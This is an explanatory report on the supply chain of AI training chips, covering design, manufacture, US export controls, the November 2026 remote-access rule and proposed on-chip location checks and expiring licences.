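# The supply chain of AI training chips: who makes, moves and runs them, and where each could be regulated or halted

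## The path of an AI training chip and the ways it could be halted

An AI training chip is a data-centre processor built for the matrix arithmetic that large AI systems rely on. Developers train such systems by running thousands of these chips together for weeks or months. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the most widely used ones, which are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because they descend from chips for drawing images. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia accounted for about half of them.

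Most of these companies do not make the chips they design. TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading-edge ones. Three firms make most of the special memory the chips need, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments already use this narrow supply chain to control which countries can get advanced chips. Campaigners and some researchers want to go further and use it to slow or stop the training of the most powerful AI systems. Whether that would work depends on which stage of the chain an order to halt applies to, because a chip takes months to make and is then used for years.

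### From design to data centre

Nvidia's Blackwell GPU illustrates the whole route, and Vera Rubin, the newer generation Nvidia now also sells, follows the same one. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the early stages. Engineers turn a list of requirements into an abstract model of the circuit's logic, then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn that model into a physical layout. They draw the layout for one manufacturing process, using a kit of technical data from the foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Moving a finished design to a different foundry therefore means redoing much of the physical design work.

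The foundry turns the layout into a set of photomasks, which work somewhat like stencils. It coats a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a mask, and etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. It repeats this layer after layer, through hundreds of steps. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so the foundry needs ASML's machines to make them. It then cuts the wafer into rectangles. Each good one is a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. A Blackwell GPU has two logic dies, joined to behave as one processor.

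High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies the dies with the data they need. It consists of stacked memory chips linked by vertical connections through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it, and Epoch AI calls it the most expensive component of an AI chip. The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the logic dies on a shared base that carries the wiring between them. This step is called advanced packaging, and an AI chip isn't usable until it is done. TSMC calls its version CoWoS.

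Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then mount the packages on boards, fit the boards into servers with ordinary processors and networking equipment, and install the servers in racks. Nvidia's main Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs. Epoch AI puts each chip's power draw at around 1,000 watts, so the GPUs in one rack draw about 72 kilowatts, not counting cooling. The building has to be ready for that load, and the chips sit in a warehouse if there isn't enough grid power.

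| Step | Who does it for Nvidia | Where, mainly | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | A year or longer |
| Logic die | TSMC | Taiwan | Three to four months |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, also Taiwan, Japan and the United States | Several months, alongside the logic die |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Several weeks |
| Board, server and rack | Foxconn and other assemblers | Taiwan, Mexico, the United States | Several weeks |
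| Shipping and installation | Distributors, cloud companies | The buyer's country | Weeks to months |
| Building and power supply | Data-centre owners | The buyer's country | One to three years, begun in advance |

The design time comes from IAPS, which got it from people familiar with the work and checked it against the 15 to 27 months between successive Google TPUs. The other times are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a queue for capacity can lengthen any of them.

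### Counting chips: H100-equivalents and TPP

A new chip may have the computing power of several old ones, so analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents rather than by counting chips. One unit is the capacity of a single H100, the Nvidia chip released in 2022. Epoch AI's total of 20 million is a plain count of chips of all ages and makes, not a figure in H100-equivalents.

US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP):

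TPP = trillions of operations a second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The multiplication by bit length is there because a chip runs faster on less precise numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, and so the H100's 16-bit figure, about 989 trillion operations a second, gives almost the same product. A designer cannot slip under a threshold by quoting the speed in a different number format. (Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip certain zeros in the data. The TPP calculation leaves that out.)

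By the same calculation, Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip that performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, has a TPP of about 36,000, or 2.3 times that of an H100. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it uses the same logic die, though it has more and faster memory. TPP doesn't account for memory, which is a weakness because memory often determines how much of its arithmetic capacity a chip can use.

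### Production, delivery and use

A production halt stops the making of new chips. The order would go to a foundry, a memory maker or a packaging plant, and would first affect wafers not yet started. Chips already in production could still be finished and sold if the order allowed it, and chips in warehouses would still ship.

A delivery halt stops shipments to buyers. Export controls are delivery halts that apply to certain buyers and countries. Factories can keep running for a while during a delivery halt, so it is less disruptive than a production halt. It is also easier to undo, because the chips made in the meantime can ship the day the order lapses.

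Neither order affects chips that are already installed. An installed GPU needs electricity, cooling, a network and occasional repair, but nothing further from TSMC, so a developer that has its chips can go on training with them. Epoch AI found that for Nvidia designs from 2017's V100 onward, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Better chips kept arriving during that period. If deliveries were cut off, developers would have nothing newer to move to, so they would probably keep the installed chips in frontier training for longer.

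Still, a delivery halt would greatly slow the growth of developers' computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that pace continues, total capacity will double roughly as fast, so nine months without deliveries would leave the world with about half the capacity it would otherwise have had. IAPS cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 40% of past growth in the computing used for training came from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs. A halt to production or delivery would cut off better chips and most of the supply of additional ones, but developers could still run training for longer and reassign chips to training from answering users' queries.

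A use halt stops training on chips already installed, and the order has to reach whoever runs the data centre or the training program. The halt could take effect within hours. The same chips both train models and serve them to customers, so an order against training alone requires some way to tell the two uses apart. An order to switch off all the chips would also stop every service that runs on them.

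### Earlier maps, and four questions

Others have mapped this supply chain for different purposes. In 2021, Saif Khan, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, mapped the semiconductor industry to compare countries' strengths and find where the United States and its allies could deny China advanced chips. He was concerned with competition between states, and AI was one of several reasons he cared about it.

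In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues apply the supply chain map to AI policy in general, an idea they trace to work by Tim Hwang in 2018. They argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because of four properties. Large clusters are detectable, since they fill buildings and draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable because, unlike copied files, they are physical objects that can be kept from someone. Their capacity is quantifiable, and few companies make them. The paper lists many measures a government might take, including a registry of chips, reports from cloud companies and a change in the overall pace of AI progress, though its authors disagree about which would be desirable. They also warn that better algorithms, smuggling and dangerous models that need little computing power would weaken such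 controls.

Two organisations that want AI development to stop have since taken up the subject. *AI Chip Supply Chain*, an interactive chart by the campaign group PauseAI, sorts companies into equipment, foundries, chip design, EDA software, memory, assembly and AI laboratories, and links suppliers to their customers. It is useful for seeing who sells to whom, but it omits distributors and the smaller cloud companies that rent out GPUs, and it gives Foxconn, which assembles servers, the name of ASE, a separate company that packages chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, has drafted an international agreement to prevent it. Such a treaty has to cover existing chips as well as the factories, so the institute's work concentrates on finding and monitoring chips.

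For judging a halt, a list of companies and their customers is only a start. Four further things matter about each of them:

1. How many firms could do the job? If a sole supplier stops, nobody can take over. If one server assembler among many stops, its rivals pick up the orders.
2. Which government can compel them? A firm may have its headquarters in one country and its plants in another, and depend on technology from a third, and each of those governments may have some hold on it.
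3. What can they observe about the chip's destination or use? A memory maker knows which packaging plant receives its stacks and has little idea who will train on the result. A data-centre operator knows who its customer is and how much power the customer's machines draw.
4. How soon would a stop be felt? If ASML shipped no more machines, the ones already in Taiwan would go on printing. If a data centre cut the power, training there would end that minute.

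The firms with the fewest rivals are at the start of the supply chain, so they do their work long before any training run and know little about it. But the firms that could stop a run today are more numerous and more scattered.

### Export licences, the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

Most of the law that already binds these companies is American export law, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces. Its controls on advanced computing chips date from a rule it released on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

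The basic instrument is the export licence, which a seller must have before shipping a controlled item to a given place or user. The requirement also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. For years, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips bound for China. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 is below that threshold, and Blackwell is well above it. One condition is that a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to US customers.

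An export licence does not guarantee a sale. Records that a House committee chairman released in November show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations rather than to whole countries. Nobody may send controlled goods to a listed organisation without a licence, wherever it is. On 23 November BIS added seven South-East Asian firms, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer that faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Listing is quick, but it covers only the organisations named, so a buyer can get around it by setting up a new company.

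Both instruments must reach beyond the US border to matter much for chips, because a GPU can go from a Taiwanese foundry to a Malaysian data centre without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US control to certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment, and every leading-edge foundry relies on American machines and American EDA software. A chip covered by the rule remains covered inside a foreign-made board or server (National Law Review, 2026).

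The two can also work together. In October 2023, BIS listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries. It marked the entries so that foundries in any country had to halt deliveries to these companies unless the foundries had a US licence, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

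All of this law concerned the movement of goods. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in a third country, and BIS had itself advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, since the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the agency's attempt to shut that door. The announcement from BIS (2026) bears the date 15 November and says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule and wrote it. The agency filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect on publication three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As an interim final rule it binds at once while the agency takes comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. (Readers who look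 up the text will find "Super Intelligence" where they expect "artificial intelligence", a substitution that follows an executive order.)

The rule's main provision requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate of about 750. Other provisions cover foundries, packaging contractors and countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning the movement of lawfully sold chips to unlicensed users or places.

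The rule is new in that it still applies after chips are delivered. A foreign data centre that starts renting capacity above the threshold to a covered company needs authorisation, even if it installed the chips long before. Centres already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. This is the closest current US export law comes to halting the use of chips, but its scope is narrow. It depends on who the customer is, and does not restrict what an American or European developer trains on the same machines.

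The restriction on remote access may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress to regulate such access.

The November rule also formally rescinds BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which was issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with countries in tiers, and added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, but the text remained in the regulations and companies could not be sure which parts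 still applied. The November rule removes both the tiers and the weights control, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### Three chip measures in the defence bill

Congress is meanwhile trying to write tighter limits into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets US defence policy. A later administration could not undo limits in statute by regulation. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026), and negotiators began merging the two.

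Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg in early December that the leaders of both chambers and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach three chip measures to the merged bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern and restrict remote access to these chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines, first through talks with allies and then by applying US controls abroad. Eastland reports that the Overwatch ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised draft that would make it permanent.

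Her sources expected the merged text within days of the banking chairman's approval on 3 December. In early December the text had not appeared, and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century, which favours the three measures. The sitting Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

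## Chip designers and the software they design with

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, all American companies, design most of the world's AI training chips. Together with China's Huawei, they shipped computing capacity equal to about 4.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's chart *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which appears to use Epoch AI's sales dataset. Nvidia supplied nearly two-thirds of that capacity.

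| Designer | Chip family | H100-equivalents, Q4 2025 | Share | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs | 2.96 million | 65.5% | Cloud companies and AI developers generally |
| Google | TPU | 976,000 | 21.6% | Google, and increasingly Anthropic |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs | 226,000 | 5.0% | Meta, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Amazon | Trainium | 221,000 | 4.9% | Amazon's cloud, largely for Anthropic |
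| Huawei | Ascend | 132,000 | 2.9% | Chinese companies |

For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives sales of more than 10 million H100-equivalents and a cumulative total of about 20 million. (That is also roughly the plain count of chips shipped. The match is a coincidence: weak older chips and powerful newer ones happen to average out at about one H100 each.)

According to the newest figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. This was equivalent to 2 million H100s and double the capacity shipped the quarter before, but TPU output had barely grown in the first half of the year. If the whole market kept to Epoch AI's trend of 2.5-fold growth a year, it shipped around 9 million H100-equivalents that quarter, and Google's share was still a little over a fifth.

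Other American programmes are much smaller. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had installed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but Epoch AI thinks most were early versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft uses its Maia chip to some extent but has published little about it. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that OpenAI's first chip, designed with Broadcom, began shipping this year. Intel hoped to sell at least 200,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025 and probably fell short. Epoch AI guesses that all the designers outside its dataset account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

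### Designers that sell to anyone, and designers that mostly don't

Nvidia and AMD are merchant designers, meaning they sell to any customer who can pay and whom the law allows. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft design chips mainly for their own data centres.

Price is a large part of why companies such as Google design their own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a B200 would sell for $30,000 to $40,000, and Epoch AI estimates that it costs about $6,400 to make. Google pays Broadcom around $12,000 for a TPU v7, which does about as much arithmetic as a B200. Google's own design costs come on top of that, but the price difference is large enough to pay for many engineers.

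A rule on sales binds companies that sell their chips, but may miss those that design chips for their own use. If Congress required a licence for every sale of a training chip, Nvidia would have to stop shipping until it had licences, while Google could argue that moving its own TPUs into its own buildings is not a sale. However, Google designs only the TPU's overall architecture. Broadcom does the physical design, places the manufacturing orders with TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google, so the rule would still cover TPUs if it counted that sale. Amazon would be harder to cover because it owns its chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and gives outside firms a smaller role. Rules that cover deliveries avoid this problem. US export law already works this way, so Google would need a licence to ship controlled TPUs to its own data centre in a restricted country, even without a sale.

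Based on figures for late 2025, a halt that covered only the merchants, Nvidia and AMD, would have stopped about 71% of new capacity and left Google and Amazon with nearly all the rest. Google already held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes that lead to its TPUs. Oracle has no chip of its own and fills its data centres with Nvidia and AMD hardware, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Microsoft and Meta would have lost most of their new supply, while Anthropic, which trains on both TPUs and Trainium, would have lost much less. A merchant-only halt would therefore slow some developers while their rivals carried on, and the slowed companies would have strong reason to oppose it.

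The two groups also increasingly overlap. Google has begun to sell TPU systems to outside customers, and SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* puts Anthropic's demand at at least a million chips and names Meta as another large buyer. Broadcom is involved in most of this business. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that its chief executive, Hock Tan, described growing shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta on the company's September 2026 results call. Broadcom's AI chip revenue for the quarter was $16.7 billion, more than triple the figure a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Campaigners seldom mention Broadcom, but an order to just four companies, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, would cover nearly all the training chips designed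 outside China.

### What a designer controls

Developing a new AI chip takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. The work ends at tape-out, when the designer sends the foundry a file with the finished layout. The foundry then has what it needs to make the chip for as long as the designer keeps ordering it, so a ban on further design work would not affect production of that chip.

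Orders give the designer more immediate control. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips only when Nvidia orders them, and Nvidia also has to secure memory and packaging. All three inputs have been scarce since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components, and the four big American designers take the large majority of the packaging capacity and the HBM. Epoch AI's *AI chip components* estimates that they spent about $53 billion on components in 2025. If a government told all four to stop ordering, production would halt indirectly. TSMC would finish the wafers already in progress, which take three to four months, and then have no AI chips to make. If the government told only Nvidia to stop, its rivals would take over much of its packaging and memory, since they have been short of capacity for years and would easily find buyers. They could not use all of it at once, because each chip needs its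 own masks and a base of the right size.

When chips are scarce, the designer also decides whose orders to fill first. H100s were reportedly short throughout 2023, and a developer's place in Nvidia's queue affected when it could start training. The January 2026 licensing policy crudely regulates allocation by limiting a seller's shipments to China to half of what it ships to American customers. The GAIN AI Act would have gone further by requiring sellers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them. The Senate attached it to the defence bill in 2025, but negotiators dropped it. A government with a similar power could put a particular developer last in the queue, which would halt deliveries to that company.

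Designers have less control over chips they have already delivered. They supply drivers, the programs through which a server's operating system controls the GPU, and firmware, the code that runs on the chip's own controllers. Nvidia also supplies CUDA, the software layer on which most AI programs for its chips are built and which the OECD describes as the de facto industry standard. If Nvidia withheld updates, its customers would have unpatched security holes and growing trouble running new software. Their current training runs would continue, because an installed GPU works with the driver it has. Nvidia could switch off a chip remotely only if it had already built in a way to do so.

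A designer also has sales records, which are valuable enough that outsiders work hard to reconstruct them. To count Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI divides the company's quarterly revenue from computing hardware among chip models, using remarks from earnings calls, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. Huang has said that Nvidia earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China, or $25,000 each, which provides a check on the estimates. They are fairly accurate. For Blackwell, Epoch AI estimated about 2.5 million GPUs up to October 2025, while Huang's figure was 3 million.

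Amazon's chips were harder for Epoch AI to count. It inferred from satellite images of data centres and analysts' reports that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then told investors that the number was 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction in March 2026. For most designers, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges with a high figure about twice the low one. A regulator with the power to demand order books could replace these estimates with exact counts.

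Those books would be less exact about who ends up with the chips. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that complete H100 servers made up only about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Dell, Supermicro and other firms assembled or sold most of the remaining servers, so Nvidia may only have a record of the sale to the assembler. Nvidia knows its largest customers well and discloses what share of its revenue comes from the hyperscalers, but it is less well placed to know who is behind a smaller cloud company. Megaspeed, which BIS put on the Entity List in November, was a large and well-known customer, but it was unclear where its chips went.

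### Design software and licensed designs

Every chip designer depends on a few software companies. A training chip contains tens of billions of transistors, too many to place or check by hand. Electronic design automation (EDA) software produces the layout, simulates how signals travel through it, and checks it against the foundry's manufacturing rules. The software makers work closely with the foundries so that layouts that pass these checks can be manufactured. A new software company would need the foundries' cooperation as well as good programs.

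Synopsys and Cadence, both Californian, are the largest suppliers of chip design (EDA) software. Siemens of Germany is third, with a business built on Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company it bought in 2017. The United States can therefore regulate all three. The OECD reports that Cadence, Synopsys and Arm together have more than 60% of the EDA market and 70% of the market for licensed designs. Arm, a British company, sells designs and not EDA software, so Synopsys and Cadence must account for almost all of the EDA share.

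Licensed designs, which the industry calls IP cores, are ready-made blocks that designers add to their own chips. A block might handle a USB connection or the link to memory. Designers buy them because they save months of work and have already been proven in other products. Arm mainly sells designs for processor cores. Nvidia designs the parts of its GPUs that do arithmetic, but the Grace processor that accompanies every two GPUs in a GB200 system uses Arm cores. If Arm withdrew its licence, Nvidia's servers would be affected more than its GPUs, and Nvidia could pair the GPUs with Intel or AMD processors instead, with some loss of speed.

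Customers usually rent EDA software for two or three years at a time and run it on their own computers using a licence key. A supplier ordered to cut off a customer can immediately refuse new keys, updates, technical support and further IP cores, but the programs already installed will generally keep working until the key expires.

### The cut-off of May to July 2025

The United States restricted exports of EDA software to China for about six weeks in 2025. BIS did this without publishing a rule. It can write to a company and require it to get a licence for certain exports, starting the day the letter arrives. Cadence disclosed a letter of 23 May that required licences for EDA software and technology when any party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and withdrew its financial forecasts the same day. By the next day, it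 had told staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders. Siemens also restricted its Chinese customers' access.

As a test of compliance, this is about as good as a regulator could hope for. There were three suppliers to notify, all three obeyed, and at Synopsys the process took about a day. Synopsys earned roughly a sixth of its revenue in China, so obedience was not cheap. (The record is not spotless. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over earlier sales to a Chinese military university, some of which its staff had arranged under another organisation's name.)

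The effect on Chinese chips is much harder to find. On 2 July BIS withdrew the letters, and the three companies began to restore access. A chip takes a year or longer to design, so a team that lost support for six weeks suffered little more than a delay, especially if its keys were still valid. Synopsys did report in September that the restrictions had disrupted the start of new design projects in China and hurt its sales of IP cores. This is evidence of some damage, but Synopsys was explaining a poor quarter and also cited other causes.

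It is also unclear whether slowing Chinese design was the main purpose. BIS sent the letters during a dispute over China's limits on rare-earth exports and withdrew them as part of the settlement. They may have worked as leverage, but a cut-off that a government is ready to trade away within weeks differs from a lasting one. Chinese customers now have good reason to buy from domestic suppliers such as Empyrean where they can. Some evidence about longer cut-offs comes from Huawei, which lost normal access to American design software after the United States put it on the Entity List in 2019 and has designed several generations of AI chips since.

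Cutting off design software would be a slow way to bring about a general halt to AI training. If all three suppliers stopped serving every chip designer tomorrow, TSMC would keep making Blackwell and Rubin chips from the masks it already has. The effect would appear only when the next generation of chips failed to arrive, perhaps two years later.

### Orders to the designer

An order that restricts a designer's deliveries works much faster than one that restricts its design work. In April 2025 BIS used the same kind of letter to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Epoch AI estimates that shipments fell from about 362,000 in the first quarter of that year to 17,000 in the third. The quarterly figures are approximate because Nvidia's financial quarters don't match the calendar. The restriction also covered AMD's equivalent, the MI308, and AMD took a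 charge of about $800 million. Neither company could appeal to a foreign government for protection, and both had a lot of other business with Washington to lose.

The H20's history also shows how designers respond when they have time to study a rule. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China, and by the end of that year Nvidia was selling slightly altered versions there, the A800 and H800. BIS banned those in October 2023. By February 2024 Nvidia was shipping the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. The H20 was a cut-down Hopper, so Nvidia mostly had to disable parts of a chip it already made, which took far less time than a new design would have. Each time, Nvidia followed the letter of the rule and kept selling. Any halt that leaves weaker chips on sale will probably get the same response, and a developer that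 can buy enough of them can still train on them, though less efficiently.

The strongest argument for regulating designers is that the United States has jurisdiction over the main ones. Companies headquartered there accounted for about 97% of the capacity in Voronoi's chart. The main exceptions worldwide are Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon. BIS already uses this concentration in its rules for foundries, which let them accept orders from approved and authorised designers with fewer checks.

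However, existing powers cover much less than that 97%. BIS's letters rest on export law, and most training chips stay in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up there. BIS can send Nvidia a letter to stop it from shipping chips to Shenzhen, but to stop a delivery to a data centre in Texas, the government would need a new statute or a bold reading of its emergency powers that Nvidia and its customers would certainly challenge in court.

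## Location checks and shut-off features built into chips

Researchers have proposed built-in features that would let someone locate or stop a chip after it is sold. A chip could verify its location, stop working when a licence expires, block fast connections to chips outside an approved group, or shut down on a remote command from an authority. The stronger features would let a government halt a chip's use without relying on the data centre's operator.

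Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI through its hardware and rated how close each was to working. The mechanisms an international treaty would need most were the least developed. Current chips have some of the parts these mechanisms need, mostly for other reasons, such as keeping one cloud customer's data safe from another.

| Feature | Already in shipped chips | Possible with new software or firmware | Needs new silicon |
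|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A secret key for signing messages, in recent Nvidia GPUs | Timing the signed replies | Strong protection of the key against the chip's owner |
| Expiring licence | Signed firmware and counters of work done | Probably a weak version, for owners who cooperate | A version that a hostile owner can't easily defeat |
| Connection limit | None | Limits in the network equipment around the chips | Limits that the chip itself enforces |
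| Remote disabling | None, according to Nvidia | Refusing to renew a firmware licence | An off-switch that resists tampering |

### Timing a signed reply

Nvidia fuses keys into each H100 at manufacture, and the chip can use them to sign a message, proving which chip sent it. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

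Suppose a Malaysian company bought the chip and the landmark is in Singapore. A reply within 5 milliseconds means the signal travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of Singapore. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds, or about 26 through optical fibre, where light is slower. Relaying the messages through a machine in Malaysia wouldn't help a smuggler, because the relay adds delay.

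A slow reply proves much less, since the network may just be congested. The method also works less well near a border. Hanoi is under 200 kilometres from China, so an extra millisecond or two would make it unclear which country the chip is in.

Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmarks would be enough to verify chips' locations, and that setting them up and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million. Engineers have already demonstrated the technique on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

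The bigger problem is that a smuggler can keep a chip off the internet, where it will go on computing without responding to location checks. The missing response gives the authorities a reason to investigate, but someone then has to visit the buyer or refuse to sell it more chips.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers its customers a milder form of monitoring for free. Fleet Intelligence, which it previewed in December 2025, is a program that data-centre owners install on their servers to send readings of power, temperature, faults and utilisation to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, each GPU can also sign a report on its identity and firmware, which the service checks daily or on demand. This signed check is available only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The exclusion of older Hopper chips looks like a limit of the product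 rather than the hardware, since the location demonstration used H100s, which are Hopper chips.

How the software determines location is less clear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions communication delay along with other data from the servers. Nvidia's introduction doesn't describe any delay measurement, and says that owners group their machines by site when they enrol them. If Nvidia relies on owners to report the site, an owner could falsify the location record.

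Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that this made it a poor tool against smugglers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service, so that they can verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after shipment. The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs, or about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025.

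That share will grow, but the requirement leaves out American customers and foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds. A shell company that plans to relabel its GPUs and disappear is unlikely to install the program. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The program is also read-only, so it can report that a GPU is running but cannot stop it.

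### Licences that run out

Under an expiring-licence scheme, a chip restricts its own operation when its licence lapses. This licence is a short signed file, separate from BIS's export licences, though a government could link the two.

Ansari describes a detailed design by Petrie. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer. The issuer returns a signed licence that includes the number, and the chip checks the signature against a key in its permanent memory. If the signature is valid, the chip tops up its allowance of work, which falls with every authorised computation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit that guards it blocks part of the chip's logic, which makes the chip useless. The owner can't reuse an old licence because each request contains a new number.

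Petrie would scatter thousands of these guard circuits across the chip, so that an attacker could not remove the check by altering the chip in one place. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks this estimate is too optimistic because it leaves out the space needed for defences against known attacks on small cryptographic circuits.

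A rival design called FlexHEG puts the check in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure. The processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the server, and it can erase its keys or permanently disable the chip if someone breaks into the enclosure. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits. But everything the chip sends or receives would have to pass through this processor, and Ansari found no published measurement of how much that would slow the chip down.

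Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have proposed a gentler penalty: a GPU with an expired licence would drop to 1% of its performance. They compare it to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme that unlocks features of Intel's processors.

Any of these designs would also allow remote disabling, because the issuer could stop renewing licences. A direct command to switch off would be quicker, but an owner could block it by disconnecting the chip from the network. A chip with an expiring licence stops unless its licence is renewed, so disconnecting it would not keep it running. Choosing how long licences last is difficult. With 90-day licences, a halt may take 90 days to reach every chip, but with one-day licences, a failure at the issuer could stop much of the world's AI computing within a day.

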